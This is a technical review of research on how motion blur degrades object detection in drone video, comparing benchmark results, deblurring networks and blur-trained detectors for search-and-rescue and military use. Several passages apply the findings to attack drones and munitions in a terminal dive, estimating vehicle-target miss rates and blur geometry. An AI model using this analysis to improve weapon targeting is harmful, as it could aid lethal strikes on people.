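*Rank-Aware Quantile Activation for Motion-Robust Crop Segmentation in UAV Imagery* simulates real flight more closely. Its virtual drone moves in three directions and turns about three axes during the exposure, so the blur differs across the frame. However, the task was to separate crops from weeds, so the results provide little evidence about detecting vehicles.

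Another method averages successive frames from a high-speed camera. The GoPro dataset, named after the action camera that recorded it, uses video at 240 frames a second. The blur comes from real movement, so a passing car can blur differently from the road. But the frames are 4.2 milliseconds apart, and in a turn of 100 degrees a second the example image moves 4.7 pixels between frames. The average can therefore look like a row of overlapping copies. Some datasets fill the gaps with computer-generated frames. Video at 240 frames a second is also too slow to record a 180-hertz vibration correctly, and would show it as a 60-hertz one.

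*Realistic Blur Synthesis for Learning Image Deblurring* (Rim, Kim and colleagues, 2022) lists three more differences between averaged frames and real blur: overexposed spots, noise and the camera's own processing. The sun's glint on a windscreen, for example, is far brighter than a sensor can record. A real exposure spreads all that light along the smear, while averaging spreads only the recorded maximum, so the streak is too faint. Averaging also removes noise that a real blurred photograph would contain.

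Averaging the pixel values stored in image files to simulate blur causes a further error because those values are not proportional to the light received. If a pixel receives full white for half the exposure and black for the other half, the file should record about 73% of the maximum value, but averaging the stored values gives 50%. According to *Towards Real-World Video Deblurring by Exploring Blur Formation Process* (2022), this is one reason artificial blur can have different patterns from real blur. Applying a straight-line kernel directly to an ordinary image file causes the same error.

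A few teams have photographed real blur. Rim and colleagues built a camera with one lens and a beam splitter that sends the light to two sensors. One sensor took a single exposure of 0.1 seconds while the other took nine of 0.005 seconds. They collected 13,358 blurred pictures of 697 outdoor scenes, each with sharp versions. *Assessing the Role of Datasets in the Generalization of Motion Deblurring Methods* (2022) describes two earlier collections, Köhler and RealBlur. A robot moved a camera in front of four flat posters 62 centimetres away for Köhler, and a paired camera took pictures in low light for RealBlur.

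None of these cameras flew on a drone. Rim and colleagues held theirs by hand and used an exposure ten times as long as the 10 milliseconds in this report's examples. They also found that deblurring networks trained on one collection of real blurred images did much worse on another, so real blur from one camera may not be realistic for a different camera.

### Three detectors with fixed thresholds

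*AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) is probably the most detailed published test of blur on drone imagery. It covers the search for missing people after floods, fires, storms and earthquakes. Vinaykumar and Kamasani, from Flower Mound High School in Texas, simulated nine kinds of image damage, including smoke, dust, rain, darkness and motion blur, at three strengths. They ran everything on one consumer graphics card and released the code and results.

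Vinaykumar and Kamasani used two public datasets. HERIDAL contains wilderness photographs taken from high altitude at 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, with 337 people in its test set. SARD contains frames from lower-altitude video of actors playing injured or lost people. They used a version of SARD reduced to 640 by 640 pixels, with 1,097 people in the test set.

The researchers trained three very different detectors on the undamaged pictures. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies them. YOLOv11 does both in one pass. RT-DETR uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models. For each detector and dataset, they chose the operating threshold that best balanced precision and recall on undamaged pictures, then kept it for every later test. A fielded system works in much the same way, because its crew can't choose a new threshold for every gust.

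The motion blur ran in a straight line, in a random direction for each picture. Its length was 9, 17 or 25 pixels per 1,000 pixels of the frame's longer side. In the 1,280-pixel example camera, the mildest blur would be 11.5 pixels long and the strongest 32 pixels. The mildest almost exactly matches the smear from a turn of 100 degrees a second during a 10-millisecond exposure.

The next table gives recall at each level. The third column divides the blur length by 96 and by 32 pixels. These are the limits of the size range that includes 97% of the people in HERIDAL and 72% of those in SARD, where size is the square root of the area of the person's box.

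| Test set | Blur length | Blur ÷ person size | Faster R-CNN | RT-DETR | YOLOv11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARD | none | 0 | 0.879 | 0.888 | 0.891 |
| SARD | 6 pixels | 0.06–0.18 | 0.772 | 0.781 | 0.792 |
| SARD | 11 pixels | 0.11–0.34 | 0.567 | 0.489 | 0.613 |
| SARD | 16 pixels | 0.17–0.50 | 0.398 | 0.329 | 0.478 |
| HERIDAL | none | 0 | 0.745 | 0.792 | 0.769 |
| HERIDAL | 36 pixels | 0.38–1.1 | 0.015 | 0.003 | 0.107 |
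| HERIDAL | 68 pixels | 0.71–2.1 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.018 |
| HERIDAL | 100 pixels | 1.0–3.1 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.003 |

At the strongest blur level on HERIDAL, YOLOv11 detected one person out of 337 and the other two detectors detected none. On SARD, each detector lost 46% to 63% of its recall at the same level. Even the mildest blur, equivalent to an ordinary turn, removed 11% to 12% of recall on SARD and nearly all of it on HERIDAL.

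Blur reduced recall more than mAP50. At the strongest blur on SARD, YOLOv11 lost 46% of its recall and 32% of its mAP50, and the other two detectors showed a similar gap. The detectors therefore still drew boxes around some people, but with confidence scores below the threshold.

### Why the two datasets differ so much

The likely reason is the length of the blur relative to the size of the people. Vinaykumar and Kamasani scaled the blur to the frame, so the strongest level was 100 pixels long on HERIDAL and 16 on SARD, while most people in both sets were a similar size in pixels. At that level, the blur was one to three times the size of a typical person on HERIDAL, but at most half on SARD. For every detector, the six blurred results rank in the order of this ratio.

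The other kinds of damage support this explanation. Smoke, dust, glare and the other flood, fire and earthquake effects reduced recall by about the same amount on both sets. Each detector's average losses for each type of disaster differed between the two sets by no more than 0.07 of its original recall. Rain was the only other effect whose size depended on a length in pixels, and like blur it reduced recall far more on HERIDAL than on SARD. At its strongest, it left recall at 0.78 to 0.86 on SARD but at most 0.06 on HERIDAL.

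Blurring both sets by the same fraction of a person's size would settle the question, but Vinaykumar and Kamasani did not run that test. They warn against attributing the difference to altitude. The people in HERIDAL may also be harder to recognise for other reasons, since recall there was lower even without blur.

If the explanation is right, detection collapses when the blur is somewhere between about a third of the target's size and about its full length. In the example turn, the ratio of blur to vehicle size for a six-metre vehicle is 0.15 at 50 metres and 0.73 at 250 metres. Judging by the table, a detector might miss between a tenth and a third of such vehicles at 50 metres and almost all of them at 250. These estimates are rough because the table covers people and measures size differently.

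### Detections that disappear

Vinaykumar and Kamasani also checked whether the surviving detections stayed in the right place. For each person that a detector found both before and after the image was damaged, they measured how much the two boxes overlapped. YOLOv11's average overlap on SARD never fell below 0.78 for any of the nine kinds of damage, even where recall was close to zero, so most failures were missing boxes rather than misplaced ones.

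An operator can notice a box in the wrong place, but a frame without boxes looks the same whether the area is empty or the detector has stopped working. Vinaykumar and Kamasani conclude that human oversight can't catch this kind of failure, because there is no visible mistake. On a search flight, the crew may wrongly rule out the area. On an attack drone, a missed target may escape, but the detector could also miss a bystander next to the target.

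Under the 0.5 overlap rule, however, a box that drifts too far off the person counts as both a miss and a false alarm. The measure then excludes it, which makes the remaining boxes look steadier.

Blur on HERIDAL was an exception to the general pattern. At the mildest level, YOLOv11 kept 34 of its detections from the sharp pictures, but their average overlap was only 0.62, equivalent to shifting a box sideways by nearly a quarter of its width. Blur smears the person's outline, so the detector has less to fit the box to. A drone steering by such boxes would aim slightly off, and the error would probably change from frame to frame with the direction of the blur.

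### Low light and shorter exposures

Darkness did even more harm than blur in AegisBench. When simulated light fell by 4.5 stops, to about 1/22 of its original level, all three detectors had zero recall on both datasets. Vinaykumar and Kamasani compare this light level to dim dusk, not night. The detectors' mAP50 was also close to zero, which rules out a badly chosen threshold as the cause. YOLOv11 was trained on SARD three times from different random starting points, and each time it found nobody at this light level.

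Shortening the exposure from 10 milliseconds to 1 reduces motion blur, but it also reduces the light by 3.3 stops. In AegisBench, a loss of 2.9 stops left the best detector with a recall of 0.11. This comparison probably overstates how much recall a shorter exposure would lose, because a real camera would usually brighten the picture by turning up its gain, whereas the simulated pictures stayed dark. Vinaykumar and Kamasani list as an open question whether the darkness, the added noise or the bluish tint caused the low recall.

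Some of the loss comes from the detectors themselves. With a third of the original light, RT-DETR detected none of the people in the HERIDAL photographs, while Faster R-CNN still detected 45% of them in the same photographs.

In a test on real darkness, the SARD-trained YOLOv11 found 2 of the 759 people in 300 dusk and night images from VisDrone. Those images show lit city streets, which look very different from SARD's scenes, and the test had no daytime comparison, so darkness may explain only part of the failure.

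Training on moderately darkened pictures raised recall at the darkest level from zero to between 0.06 and 0.19. Averaged over 24 conditions with other kinds of damage, recall rose by 0.04 for Faster R-CNN but fell by 0.02 for YOLOv11 and 0.04 for RT-DETR. On the real night images, the retrained YOLOv11 found 4 people instead of 2. An improvement of nearly 0.19 on simulated images almost disappeared on real photographs, which is a good reason to distrust gains measured only on simulated blur.

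### Blur combined with noise

AegisBench applies one kind of damage at a time, but a drone at dusk records blur and noise together. An earlier study, *Image quality and object detection performance* (Bergstrom and Messinger, 2024), measured how resolution, blur and noise affected detectors' mAP, both for models trained only on good pictures and for models trained further on poor ones. It also tested whether the general image quality equation, a formula for rating overhead pictures by resolution, edge sharpness and noise, had a suitable form for predicting a detector's accuracy. It might not, because a picture that looks good to people may not be good for software.

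Bergstrom's 2023 dissertation, *Understanding Image Quality for Deep Learning-Based Computer Vision*, found that accuracy usually fell smoothly as blur or noise increased, and that resolution mattered surprisingly little under a range of conditions. The resolution finding probably doesn't apply to a vehicle six pixels long, which has too little detail to lose any.

*Raw Imagery Impacting Your AI* (2026) reports tests of three small detectors on simulated overhead images of ships, with varying resolution, sharpness and noise. Small and moderate image damage caused no sudden breakdown in detection. Severe blur combined with noise was the most consistent cause of failure across the three detectors. Responses were nonlinear and differed between detectors, so the paper advises against setting camera requirements on the assumption that a better picture always means better detection. It acknowledges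 that it has no statistical analysis of variation in the results, so some of the smaller irregularities may be due to chance.

The ship result suggests that adding up the accuracy losses from separate kinds of image damage is not a safe way to estimate their combined effect on a fast drone. A detector might tolerate the blur from a turn or the noise from poor light on its own, yet fail when both occur in one frame. Trackers showed a similar effect in the UAV-C tests with other combinations of damage.

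### Military targets and thermal cameras

Much less has been published on military recognition. In 2023, Wegner and Keßler, of the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, studied motion blur with a standard test for thermal cameras in which an observer has to tell which way a triangle points. They used neural networks as the observers. Recognition depended on the blur strength, the triangle's size, the noise, and whether the triangle or the camera was moving. A triangle is far simpler than a tank, but the dependence on both blur and target size is consistent with the AegisBench results.

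Wegner, Wiehn and Keßler (2025) write that no standard method exists for rating thermal cameras whose images go to recognition software instead of a person. They tried one possible method, in which they projected infrared scenes into real cameras and ranked the cameras by how well two kinds of recognition model performed on the recordings. This tests the real sensor, including any lag, but not the effect of aircraft movement.

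As of December 2026, no published study appears to report accuracy on both sharp and blurred images of military vehicles filmed from a small drone in flight. Armies and manufacturers may have such figures. Without them, estimates for a munition have to rely on tests on wilderness photographs of people, on street scenes and on simulated blur.

### Why there is no single percentage

The next table compares mAP50 scores for versions of the Faster R-CNN detector. The GoPro and RealBlur figures come from Sayed and Brostow, who had no hand-drawn boxes for those images and so used another detector's output on the sharp versions as ground truth.

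| Dataset | Type of blur | Target size | Sharp | Blurred | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARD | straight line, 6 pixels | mostly 32–96 pixels | 0.896 | 0.815 | 9% |
| SARD | straight line, 16 pixels | mostly 32–96 pixels | 0.896 | 0.505 | 44% |
| HERIDAL | straight line, 36 pixels | mostly 32–96 pixels | 0.785 | 0.029 | 96% |
| HERIDAL | straight line, 100 pixels | mostly 32–96 pixels | 0.785 | 0.000 | 100% |
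| GoPro | averaged high-speed frames | mixed | 0.359 | 0.196 | 45% |
| RealBlur | real, in low light | mixed | 0.424 | 0.290 | 32% |

The measured loss under blur ranges from 9% to 100%, even with the same type of detector and the same score. Changing the detector or the score adds further variation. With 16-pixel blur on SARD, YOLOv11's mAP50 falls by 32% and RT-DETR's recall falls by 63%, so two manufacturers could quote very different figures from the same images.

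The same severity level of motion blur can do different amounts of damage in different software. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) compares software that offers motion blur at levels 1 to 5, measuring the change to a picture by peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where a lower number means more damage. At level 3, the version in the style of ImageNet-C scored 20.2 decibels and one from image-quality research scored 27.7. The image-quality version left the picture unchanged at level 1, and its level 5 did about as much damage as level 1 of the ImageNet-C version. By another measure, which uses a neural network to compare the pictures, its level 5 falls between levels 2 and 3 of the ImageNet-C version. A statement that a detector "withstands level 3 motion blur" therefore means little without the name of the software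 and the blur length in pixels.

A detector's score on blurred video is also hard to interpret without its score on sharp video. In *UAV Video Deblurring via Motion-Aware Diffusion* (2026), RT-DETR scored an average precision of 21.5% on blurry VisDrone video. Blur may account for only part of that low score, since a small YOLOv8 reached an mAP50 of only 22.8 on VisDrone video without added blur in Wang and Zhang's tests.

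*DREB-Net* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested a dozen detectors on blurred versions of VisDrone and UAVDT after retraining them all on blurred pictures, so the scores don't measure how much accuracy a detector trained on sharp pictures would lose. The paper's own detector scored 0.16 on small objects and 0.79 on large ones in the blurred VisDrone set, though small objects are harder to detect in sharp pictures too.

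Averages over a whole flight can also hide the problem. Suppose a detector loses half its recall in hard turns, which make up a tenth of the footage. If the targets are spread evenly over the flight, its overall recall falls by only 5%, which would badly mislead anyone who relied on the detector during a turn.

Vinaykumar and Kamasani recommend reporting recall for each operating condition at the threshold the system will use in flight, along with a score that doesn't depend on the threshold. They also want precision reported, because some conditions mainly add false alarms. Glare, for example, raised Faster R-CNN's false alarms on SARD from 33 to 655. For blur and rain, they ask for the image size and the typical target size in pixels. Anyone who proposes a remedy should show its effect on all the other conditions and on real images.

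They also suggest that the drone warn the crew when conditions are too poor for the detector. A light sensor could trigger the warning in darkness. The drone already has most of what it needs to warn of blur from turning, because it can calculate the length of the smear from its gyroscope reading, the exposure time and the focal length.

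## Deblurring images and training on blurred ones

Software may still be able to extract useful information from a blurred frame. One option is to deblur the frame, reconstructing the sharp image before the detector runs. The other is to train the detector on blurred images, so that it learns to recognise a blurred truck without sharpening the image first. Unlike a gimbal or a shorter exposure, neither method prevents blur, so both depend on the detail the camera recorded.

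### Reversing a known blur

Deblurring starts from a simple model of how the image formed:

blurred image = sharp image ∗ blur kernel + noise

The ∗ sign stands for convolution, which spreads each point of the sharp image along the kernel and adds up the results. For stripes of a given spacing, this multiplies the contrast by a fixed number, the MTF at that spacing. Software that has the exact kernel can restore the contrast by dividing by that number.

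The division also amplifies the noise. An 11-pixel smear leaves stripes 22 pixels apart with 0.64 of their contrast. Dividing by 0.64 restores the contrast, but the noise was added after the blur, so it becomes 1.6 times as strong. Stripes 11.5 pixels apart keep less than a twentieth of their contrast, and restoring them amplifies the noise 22 times. Stripes exactly 11 pixels apart lose all their contrast, so amplification cannot restore them.

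The Wiener filter, a classic deblurring method, restores detail at each spacing only as far as the noise allows. It multiplies the blurred contrast by k ÷ (k² + r), where k is the MTF at that spacing and r is the power of the noise divided by the power of the original detail. Stripes 7.3 pixels apart, for example, keep about a fifth of their contrast after blurring. If the original detail was ten times as strong as the noise (r = 0.01), the filtered stripes have 82% of their original contrast. If the two were equally strong (r = 1), they have 4%. Deblurring therefore works best in good light, when the camera could often have avoided the blur with a shorter exposure.

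### Unknown kernels

Software on a drone rarely has the exact kernel, so it usually has to estimate both the kernel and the sharp image from one picture, and more than one pair can fit. For example, a plain vehicle 15 pixels long, smeared over 11 pixels, leaves the same streak as a vehicle 11 pixels long with 36% more contrast, smeared over 15 pixels. Noise increases the number of pairs that fit.

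A gyroscope narrows the range of possible blur kernels because it measures the camera's rotation during the exposure. It can't measure the vehicle's movement, though. In a turn or a roll, the software also needs a different kernel for each part of the frame.

Many recent methods use a neural network trained on pairs of blurred and sharp images to predict the sharp image directly, without estimating a kernel. Such a network can do much worse on types of blur absent from its training data. *SloMoDeblur* (2025) introduces more than 42,000 image pairs made from slow-motion iPhone video, and reports that leading deblurring networks performed substantially worse on them.

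### Invented detail

Several sharp images can fit the same blurred one, but the network outputs only one. It fills in missing detail with whatever its training images make likely, so a restored vehicle can have crisp windows that the camera never recorded. *Looks Too Good To Be True* (Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "hallucinations" for realistic details that are absent from the true image.

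Suppose a pixel could equally well have been black or white. A cautious restoration method makes it grey, which is always half wrong and makes the picture look soft. A method that aims for realism must pick black or white, so it is completely wrong half the time and its average squared error is twice as large. Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for image restoration in general, using a measure of how widely the errors spread. They show that a method whose pictures are statistically indistinguishable from real ones has at least twice the uncertainty that the damage itself leaves. They tested only enlarging small images and filling in missing areas, but the proof doesn't depend on the kind of damage.

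Comparing a restored image with the recorded one may not reveal false details added during restoration. *HalluGen* (2025) describes a way to produce such errors deliberately, and the resulting images match the recorded data even though they contain plausible but incorrect structures.

Restoration can also introduce detection errors. *TaskGuard* (Pham, 2026) shows a rainy image in which a detector correctly labelled a cow. After software removed the rain, the detector labelled the cow a horse, with higher confidence. In another image, it detected a nonexistent car only after restoration. Both cases involve rain, not blur, but a deblurring network fills in missing detail in much the same way. For an operator, mislabelling the cow is worse than missing it, because the restored picture looks better and the confidence score is higher.

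### Sayed and Brostow's comparison

Sayed and Brostow's study is still the fullest comparison of the two remedies. For the first, they put a deblurring network in front of a Faster R-CNN detector trained on COCO. For the second, they trained the detector further on COCO photographs, 90% with simulated blur and 10% sharp. They tested each version on GoPro, RealBlur and REDS. REDS is a third collection of paired images and, like GoPro, creates blur by averaging video frames.

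The table gives mAP50 out of 100, with the score on sharp images first and the score on blurred ones second.

| Approach | GoPro | RealBlur | REDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified detector | 35.9 / 19.6 | 42.4 / 29.0 | 42.0 / 24.4 |
| Deblurring first | 10.6 / 2.2 | 31.5 / 28.8 | 40.6 / 31.8 |
| Training on blur | 32.4 / 26.5 | 40.9 / 35.6 | 37.0 / 29.2 |
| Both | 12.5 / 5.1 | 32.5 / 28.9 | 34.5 / 28.4 |

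Training on blurred images raised the score on all three blurred sets by 5 to 7 points, but lowered it on the sharp images by 1.5 to 5 points. The gain on RealBlur is the most encouraging, because its images are real blurred photographs and the detector had trained only on simulated blur.

Deblurring added more than 7 points on REDS, a larger gain than training on blur gave. On RealBlur it made almost no difference to the score on blurred images and lowered the score on sharp ones by 11 points. Running a deblurring network on every frame of a drone's video could therefore make recognition worse whenever the picture is sharp.

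The drop to 2.2 on GoPro looks like the result of a fault in that test. The deblurring network should have done well, because it came from the team that made GoPro and the test included the images the team had trained it on. Even on sharp GoPro images, the score fell to 10.6 after deblurring. When Sayed and Brostow made new blurred frames from the same videos, deblurring raised the score from 22.3 to 26.7, but training on blurred images still did better, raising it to 30.8.

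The results also call for caution because the scores measure agreement with DetectoRS, the detector that supplied the reference boxes. If the tested detector finds an object that DetectoRS missed, it counts as a false alarm. None of the footage comes from a drone. The deblurring network dates from 2017 and made processing 12 times slower, and newer networks restore images better.

Sayed and Brostow also tested the remedies on COCO photographs with increasing amounts of simulated blur, and here the boxes were hand-drawn. The table gives mAP50 for each camera path length, assuming the paper measures it in pixels. The smear may be shorter than the path, because a shaky path can double back.

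| Path length | Unmodified | Deblurring first | Training on blur | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 58.5 | 55.5 | 56.5 | 53.9 |
| 4 pixels | 51.0 | 49.2 | 54.9 | 51.5 |
| 10 pixels | 32.6 | 42.1 | 52.4 | 48.4 |
| 19 pixels | 15.8 | 30.3 | 46.9 | 40.4 |
| 48 pixels | 8.8 | 12.7 | 37.6 | 23.9 |
| 96 pixels | 4.6 | 6.3 | 31.4 | 15.9 |

Deblurring helped the unmodified detector most at moderate levels of blur. It made detection slightly worse at 4 pixels of blur, and at 96 pixels little detail was left to restore. Training the detector on blurred images worked better at every level, but the test favoured this method because the same program generated the blur for training and testing, while the deblurring network had learned from a different kind of blur. The paper also reports identical scores for its three types of camera movement, so these are either averages or a copying error.

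### Where a smeared object is

Blurring training images can make their labels inaccurate. A person draws a box around a car in the sharp photograph, and the blurring program then smears the car beyond the box. A detector trained with the original box learns to exclude part of the blurred car.

Sayed and Brostow tried two corrections. They first centred the blur on the original box, then trained other versions of the detector on boxes expanded to cover every position the object occupied during the exposure. For a vehicle 15 pixels long with an 11-pixel smear, the expanded box is 26 pixels long.

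Expanded boxes appear easier to learn. At the longest exposure, a detector trained and scored on them reached 38.4, compared with 31.4 for one trained and scored on ordinary boxes. The two scores use different definitions of a correct box, so they aren't strictly comparable. In sample pictures, though, the detectors trained on expanded boxes found objects the others missed altogether.

The expanded box is less useful to software that needs the object's size or exact position. A program that judged distance from box length would place the 15-pixel vehicle at 58% of its true distance. Sayed and Brostow reply that the ordinary box has a similar flaw, since the middle of a streak shows where the object was halfway through the exposure rather than at the end. In the example turn, the difference is 5.5 pixels. A tracker can correct for it if the gyroscope readings and the frames share an accurate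 clock, but a test score doesn't show whether a system makes this correction.

### Specialist networks

A single detector trained on every kind of blur loses some accuracy on sharp images. Sayed and Brostow recovered most of that accuracy by training several detectors and using a small network to select one for each frame. One detector handles sharp and lightly blurred images, and three handle long exposures, one for each type of camera movement. The network is ten times faster than the detectors, and on simulated blur it selected the right detector 93% of the time.

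On sharp COCO photographs, the group scored 58.6, about the same as the unmodified detector's 58.5. At the longest exposure, it scored 35.9, compared with 31.4 for the single blur-trained detector. The best version, which also trained on random changes to pixel values such as brightness, scored 28.2 on blurred GoPro images, 36.4 on RealBlur and 32.6 on REDS. Even on REDS, where deblurring did best, this version scored slightly higher than deblurring.

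This approach requires memory for four detectors, and choosing the wrong one can greatly reduce accuracy. The detector specialized for long, nearly straight smears scored only 14.8 on sharp images. On a drone, gyroscope readings could probably help with the choice.

### Restoring real drone video

*Report on UG2+ Challenge Track 1* (Banerjee, VidalMata and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition to improve recognition by processing video first. Six teams entered 16 algorithms. The organisers ran each one on footage from fixed-wing drones, gliders and hand-held cameras, then passed the results to a YOLOv3 detector that they had trained further on the same kinds of footage. The drone videos came from YouTube and contained shake, blur, haze and compression artefacts.

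The best entry improved detection on the drone video by 0.02% over the unprocessed frames. On the hand-held video, the best gain was 0.32%. The test was too hard to show that restoration is useless on real drone footage. The detector's mAP50 on the unprocessed drone frames was only 0.61 out of 100, against 88.6 on the validation frames, because the organisers had chosen rare objects and difficult conditions. Most entries sharpened edges, raised the resolution or removed compression marks, and none was mainly a motion deblurrer.

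In the competition's second task, classifying objects in video, many entries slightly improved the accuracy of one standard classifier, VGG16, on the drone footage. But the leading entries from every team reduced the accuracy of another, ResNet50. Restoration tuned for one network may therefore make another less accurate, so a manufacturer that updates its detector needs to test the restoration step again.

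One team, from the photo-app company Meitu, trained its software to help the detector instead of improving the picture. Images processed this way may look wrong to the operator. The team's images had obvious visual flaws, but they beat the other entries on some of the hardest detection scores.

### Newer deblurring methods

Deblurring has improved a great deal since then. *UAV Video Deblurring via Motion-Aware Diffusion*, from August 2026, uses the blurred frame to guide a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step to produce an image. Such models are usually slow, but this one saves time by working on a compressed version of each frame, with more detail when the drone is moving fast than when it is steady. It also uses the eight previous frames, aligning them with the current one and suppressing the areas that don't match.

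Using a diffusion model to deblur VisDrone video raised an RT-DETR detector's average precision from 21.5 to 35.1 and its mAP50 from 45.2 to 64.7. Most of the gain in average precision doesn't depend on the diffusion model, since an earlier video deblurrer, Shift-Net+, reached 33.8.

Using several frames seems to matter more. With only one previous frame, the average precision was 31.0, about 4 points lower. When a camera vibrates, a sharper earlier frame may contain detail missing from the current one, so the software has to generate less of it.

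The result is promising, but the blur was simulated, and the results table omits the most important comparisons, with the original, unblurred video and with a detector trained on blurred images. Without the first, we can't tell how much of the lost accuracy deblurring recovered. Deblurring took 40 milliseconds a frame on hardware that the paper doesn't name. That allows at most 25 frames a second, not counting the time for detection, and a cheap drone's computer would probably be much slower.

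Two other papers do include the undamaged images, though both mix blur with other kinds of damage. In *CoRE-UIR* (2026), restoring images with simulated damage recovered 75.7% of the mAP50 lost by a detector trained only on clean aerial images. *Compositional-Degradation UAV Image Restoration* (2026) tested drone images with several kinds of damage at once. The detector's mAP50 fell from 54.2 to 9.7, and the best restoration method raised it to 25.2, recovering about 35% of the loss. Restoration evidently recovers less when several kinds of damage overlap, as they do when a drone shakes at dusk.

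### Training detection and deblurring together

A detector locates and identifies objects using internal measurements called features, so it doesn't need a good-looking picture. Several teams have therefore built deblurring into the detector.

Li and colleagues gave DREB-Net two branches. One detects objects, and the other is trained to reproduce the sharp image from the blurred one. The early layers of both feed into the detector, so they learn to pick out detail that survives blur. On the drone, only those early layers of the restoration branch run, because detection doesn't need the restored image. Another module adjusts the strength of coarse and fine detail separately.

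On blurred VisDrone images, the basic detector reached an mAP50 of 28.3. Adding the restoration branch raised this to 30.4, a better way of combining the two branches raised it to 33.4, and the detail module brought the full design to 34.4. Every version was trained on blurred images, so these gains are in addition to any benefit from that training.

The full network ran at about 12 frames a second on a workstation graphics card. A lighter version ran at 32 frames a second and scored 32.0, which may suit a drone better. Li and colleagues kept the boxes from the sharp images, so the label problem remains. They also tested DREB-Net on six clips with real blur, where its mAP50 for cars was 7 to 12 points higher than that of CenterNet, an ordinary detector. The gain carried over to real footage, but the sample was small and they chose the clips themselves.

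*Blur-Robust Detection via Feature Restoration* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach to infrared images from a moving camera used to detect other drones. During training, its network, JFD3, processes a sharp and a blurred copy of each image and learns to make the blurred copy's features match those of the sharp one. In use, it needs only the blurred image. The restoration part is tiny, and the whole network ran at about 26 frames a second on a powerful desktop graphics card.

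They trained all the methods on simulated blur and tested the leading ones on real blurred images as well. The table gives mAP50 out of 100.

| Approach | Simulated blur | Real blur |
|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR, trained on blur | 71.6 | 48.0 |
| D-FINE, trained on blur | 72.2 | 51.4 |
| Deblurring, then RT-DETR | 67.3 | 41.9 |
| Deblurring, then D-FINE | 66.0 | 43.7 |
| DREB-Net | 71.0 | 52.0 |
| JFD3 | 76.7 | 62.3 |

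Deblurring images first gave lower scores than training on blurred ones in every pairing, even though the table shows only the best of the four deblurring networks. With the worst network, RT-DETR's score on simulated blur fell to 19.5. Every method also scored at least 14 points lower on real blur than on simulated blur, so a manufacturer's results on simulated blur are likely to overstate its system's performance on real blur.

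A detector trained only on sharp infrared images scored 0.7 on the simulated blur, which is close to total failure. Wang and colleagues report 66.0 after deblurring, but that figure is identical to the table's result for D-FINE, which they had retrained. The rise may therefore not be due to deblurring alone.

In the breakdown by blur severity, deblurring followed by RT-DETR scored half a point more than JFD3 on mild blur and 2 points less on severe blur. These small gaps are hard to reconcile with an overall difference of more than 9 points, so the breakdown deserves little weight.

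### When deblurring helps

Papers on restoration often report that it consistently improves detection. *UAV Video Deblurring via Motion-Aware Diffusion* reports this for all five deblurring methods in its results, and *Compositional-Degradation UAV Image Restoration* for every restoration method it tested. Both papers left the detector unchanged. Such a detector has usually been trained mostly on sharp images, and deblurring makes blurred images more like the ones it was trained on.

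Deblurring images first usually doesn't help a detector that was trained on blurred ones. In Sayed and Brostow's tests, running the deblurring network before the blur-trained detector lowered the detector's score on all three blurred sets and at every level of blur on COCO. Feeding deblurred images to a version of JFD3 lowered its mAP50 from 76.3 to 70.3.

Deblurring a single frame adds general knowledge of what sharp scenes look like, but no new information about the particular scene. A detector can learn the equivalent from blurred training images without producing a sharp image first. A deblurrer that uses several frames does have extra information, so it could still help a detector trained on blurred images, but the August 2026 results don't cover this.

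Satellite images provide a counterexample. *Rethinking Satellite Image Restoration for Onboard AI* (2026) trained separate detectors on original, degraded and restored images. In the harder test, the detector trained on degraded images lost 8.6% in mAP50 and 22.8% in precision, and the one trained on restored images recovered most of both losses. A satellite camera probably blurs its images in much the same way each time, which would make the blur easier to reverse than a drone's. The result also suggests that teams using deblurring should train their detectors on deblurred images.

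Deblurring makes detection worse on some images even when it improves the average. Pham applied a modern restoration network to COCO photographs with simulated damage and found that deblurring increased the detector's error in 7.8% of the motion-blurred images. Removing rain increased the error in 32.5% of the rainy images, so motion blur was a fairly favourable case.

Pham's own program, TaskGuard, tries to predict which restored images will make detection worse. It checks whether the changes fall on parts of the image the detector is sensitive to, and keeps the blurred original if they seem unhelpful. This reduced the share of motion-blurred images on which restoration worsened detection from 7.8% to 4.8%. Average precision was slightly lower than when every image was deblurred (50.1 against 50.6), because the program also rejected some useful restorations. Restoration and detection took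 about two thirds of a second per image on a workstation graphics card, and the check added more. That is too slow for live detection on a small drone, but not for searching recorded footage after a flight.

For most small drones, training on blur is the better first choice. It adds no computation in flight if the developer uses a single detector, and it avoids the risk of deblurring inventing detail that the camera didn't record. But it requires access to the training process, so an army or rescue service that buys a closed product can't retrain the detector. It might reasonably try deblurring instead, testing it on both sharp and blurred frames. If people review the detections, they should see the recorded frame as well as the restored one.

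Both remedies become less effective as the blur grows. On COCO, even the specialist networks lost more than a third of their accuracy at the longest exposure, and most objects in COCO are much larger than a distant vehicle filmed from a drone. No published remedy appears to have been tested on the kind of blur in AegisBench's HERIDAL images, where the blur was up to three times as long as a person.

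Software can also discard the worst frames. *LOVON* (2025) describes a walking robot that measures the sharpness of each frame and replaces badly blurred ones with the last good frame. This increased the rate of usable frames by 25%, although part of that gain is probably automatic, since a repeated good frame counts as good again. The method suits a robot walking at less than a metre a second. In the example turn, the box from the last good frame would be more than 100 pixels out of place after three discarded frames. The drone would have to use its gyroscope to move the box, and it would get no new information about the target until the picture cleared.

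## Recognition during a terminal dive

A munition in a terminal dive, the final approach in which it flies at its target, cannot wait for a blurred picture to clear or circle for another look, as a drone in level flight can. Its camera also moves towards the scene instead of across it, which changes the blur, the target's size in the image and the time left to notice a mistake.

### How the picture changes

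When a camera moves straight ahead, the scene spreads outwards from the point it is moving towards, as it does through a car's windscreen. Objects near the edge of the picture slide outwards fastest, and everything speeds up as the camera gets closer. The smear during one exposure is:

expansion blur = distance from the image centre in pixels × speed × exposure time ÷ range

At 30 metres a second, the drone covers 30 centimetres during a 10-millisecond exposure. An object 300 pixels from the centre of the image smears by 1.8 pixels at a range of 50 metres and by 9 pixels at 10 metres. Blur at the centre is close to zero. The table shows a dive at this speed, as recorded by the example camera at 30 frames a second, with a six-metre vehicle side-on in the middle of the picture.

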